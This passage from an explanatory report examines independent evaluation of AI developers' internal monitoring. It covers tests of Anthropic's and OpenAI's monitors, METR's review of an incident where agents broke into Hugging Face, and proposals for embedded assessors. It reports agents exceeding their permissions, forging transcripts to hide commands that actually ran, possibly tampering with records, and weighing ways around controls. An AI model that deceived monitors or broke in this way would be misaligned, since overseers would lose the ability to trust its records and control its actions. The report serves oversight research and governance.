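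Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but he thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. As a hypothetical example, if each attack had an independent 20% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of ten attacks would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but on average eight of the ten would get through. Catching one would alert the company, which could then look for the others, provided the agent had not tampered with the records.

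The agents of the time were also poor at planning such attacks. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A human researcher who judged 12 of the ideas got about 90% right. Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring therefore depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. Their ignorance is weak long-term protection, because newer models may reason better about the monitoring or come across its code.

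The pilot fed into a wider study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what its agents had done. Unlike Rein, who tested a defence, the evaluators were reconstructing an incident.

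| | Anthropic's monitoring | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One, for three weeks | Three, for six days |
| What they could see | Relevant internal systems, with staff available to answer questions | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, 1.2 million message-board entries, and nine researchers to question |
| What they could not see or did not cover | Systems outside the chosen part | The main model, which they could not run; infrastructure data, except what OpenAI supplied; how well the safeguards and OpenAI's response had worked |
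| What became public | The main findings; the full 26-page report stayed private | A long report, after redactions by OpenAI |

OpenAI had planned to give METR's evaluators two days. It invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data, and they say the additional transcripts greatly strengthened their report. But the review did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent another incident. Outsiders could therefore learn from METR how the agents had cooperated, but had to rely on OpenAI to judge whether the new controls were adequate.

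The evidence was also hard to read and partly unreliable. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, and METR estimates that they did this at least once in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments, but a monitor that reads only transcripts could miss a larger case. Comparing transcripts with a separate log, such as a record of network traffic, would make false commands easier to detect.

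Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR had no specific evidence that the agents lied but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

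Rein and Kaufman's test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, also took three weeks. Two companies are a small sample, but at both, a skilled outsider with inside access found problems in the monitoring that the company had missed.

### From pilots to continuous assessment

In September, Charnock and colleagues, from GovAI and other institutions, proposed making such assessments permanent. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned. Under the proposal, evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request.

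Under the proposal, evaluators would work continuously, because monitoring systems change so often that findings quickly become outdated. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, from which the developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for responding, and serious problems that remained unsolved would go to the board and eventually to a government body. The proposal focuses on developers' internal use of AI, so these evaluators would not inspect the permissions that a customer like PocketOS gives its agent.

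Anthropic has moved partway toward independent checks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members and uses company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations to do the assessments. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has a six-week pilot on OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will assess a large training run and has preliminarily agreed to test the monitors again. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. As announced, none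 of the four assessments centres on agents' permissions and sandboxes, the second subject on GovAI's list.

Critics say OpenAI's programme is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

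Access to Slack would matter in an assessment of controls. Employees' messages to each other may be the clearest record of a decision like the one on 27 June to let the run continue despite an alert. An evaluator who sees only the monitor's output would find that the monitor had worked.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator who can read source code and talk to engineers will learn things that competitors or attackers would like to know. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is safer than working remotely, because evaluators can use company devices and leave sensitive material in the building. They also suggest a waiting period before an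 evaluator may join a competitor. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they examined.

Secrecy rules can also weaken the findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because readers learn that information is missing, even though they don't learn what it is.

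A developer may also fear that a critical report will end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to take part. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers who do take part will largely have to bear it, since assessments that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

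To reduce the risk, they suggest a possible exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, but this goes too far. If ten companies were assessed and the three that did badly withdrew, the public would see seven good reports and no bad ones. An exit clause would be much less harmful if the evaluator could announce that a company had used it.

Outside evaluation is expensive, but far less so than a serious incident. During its six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for, and company staff had to assemble data in the middle of their own investigation. The break-in itself stopped some of OpenAI's training for weeks. Qualified evaluators are scarcer than funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and every person it sends to one of them is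 unavailable for other research.

Keeping evaluators independent is the most difficult problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But evaluators still depend on the company for access. While drafting its report on the break-in, METR was aware that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

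GovAI's proposal would help by fixing the terms in advance and giving evaluators the final say over the text. A legal right of access would help more, because evaluators, like bank examiners, would not need the goodwill of the company they examine to return the next year. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial step, since a developer must have an auditor but can still choose which one.
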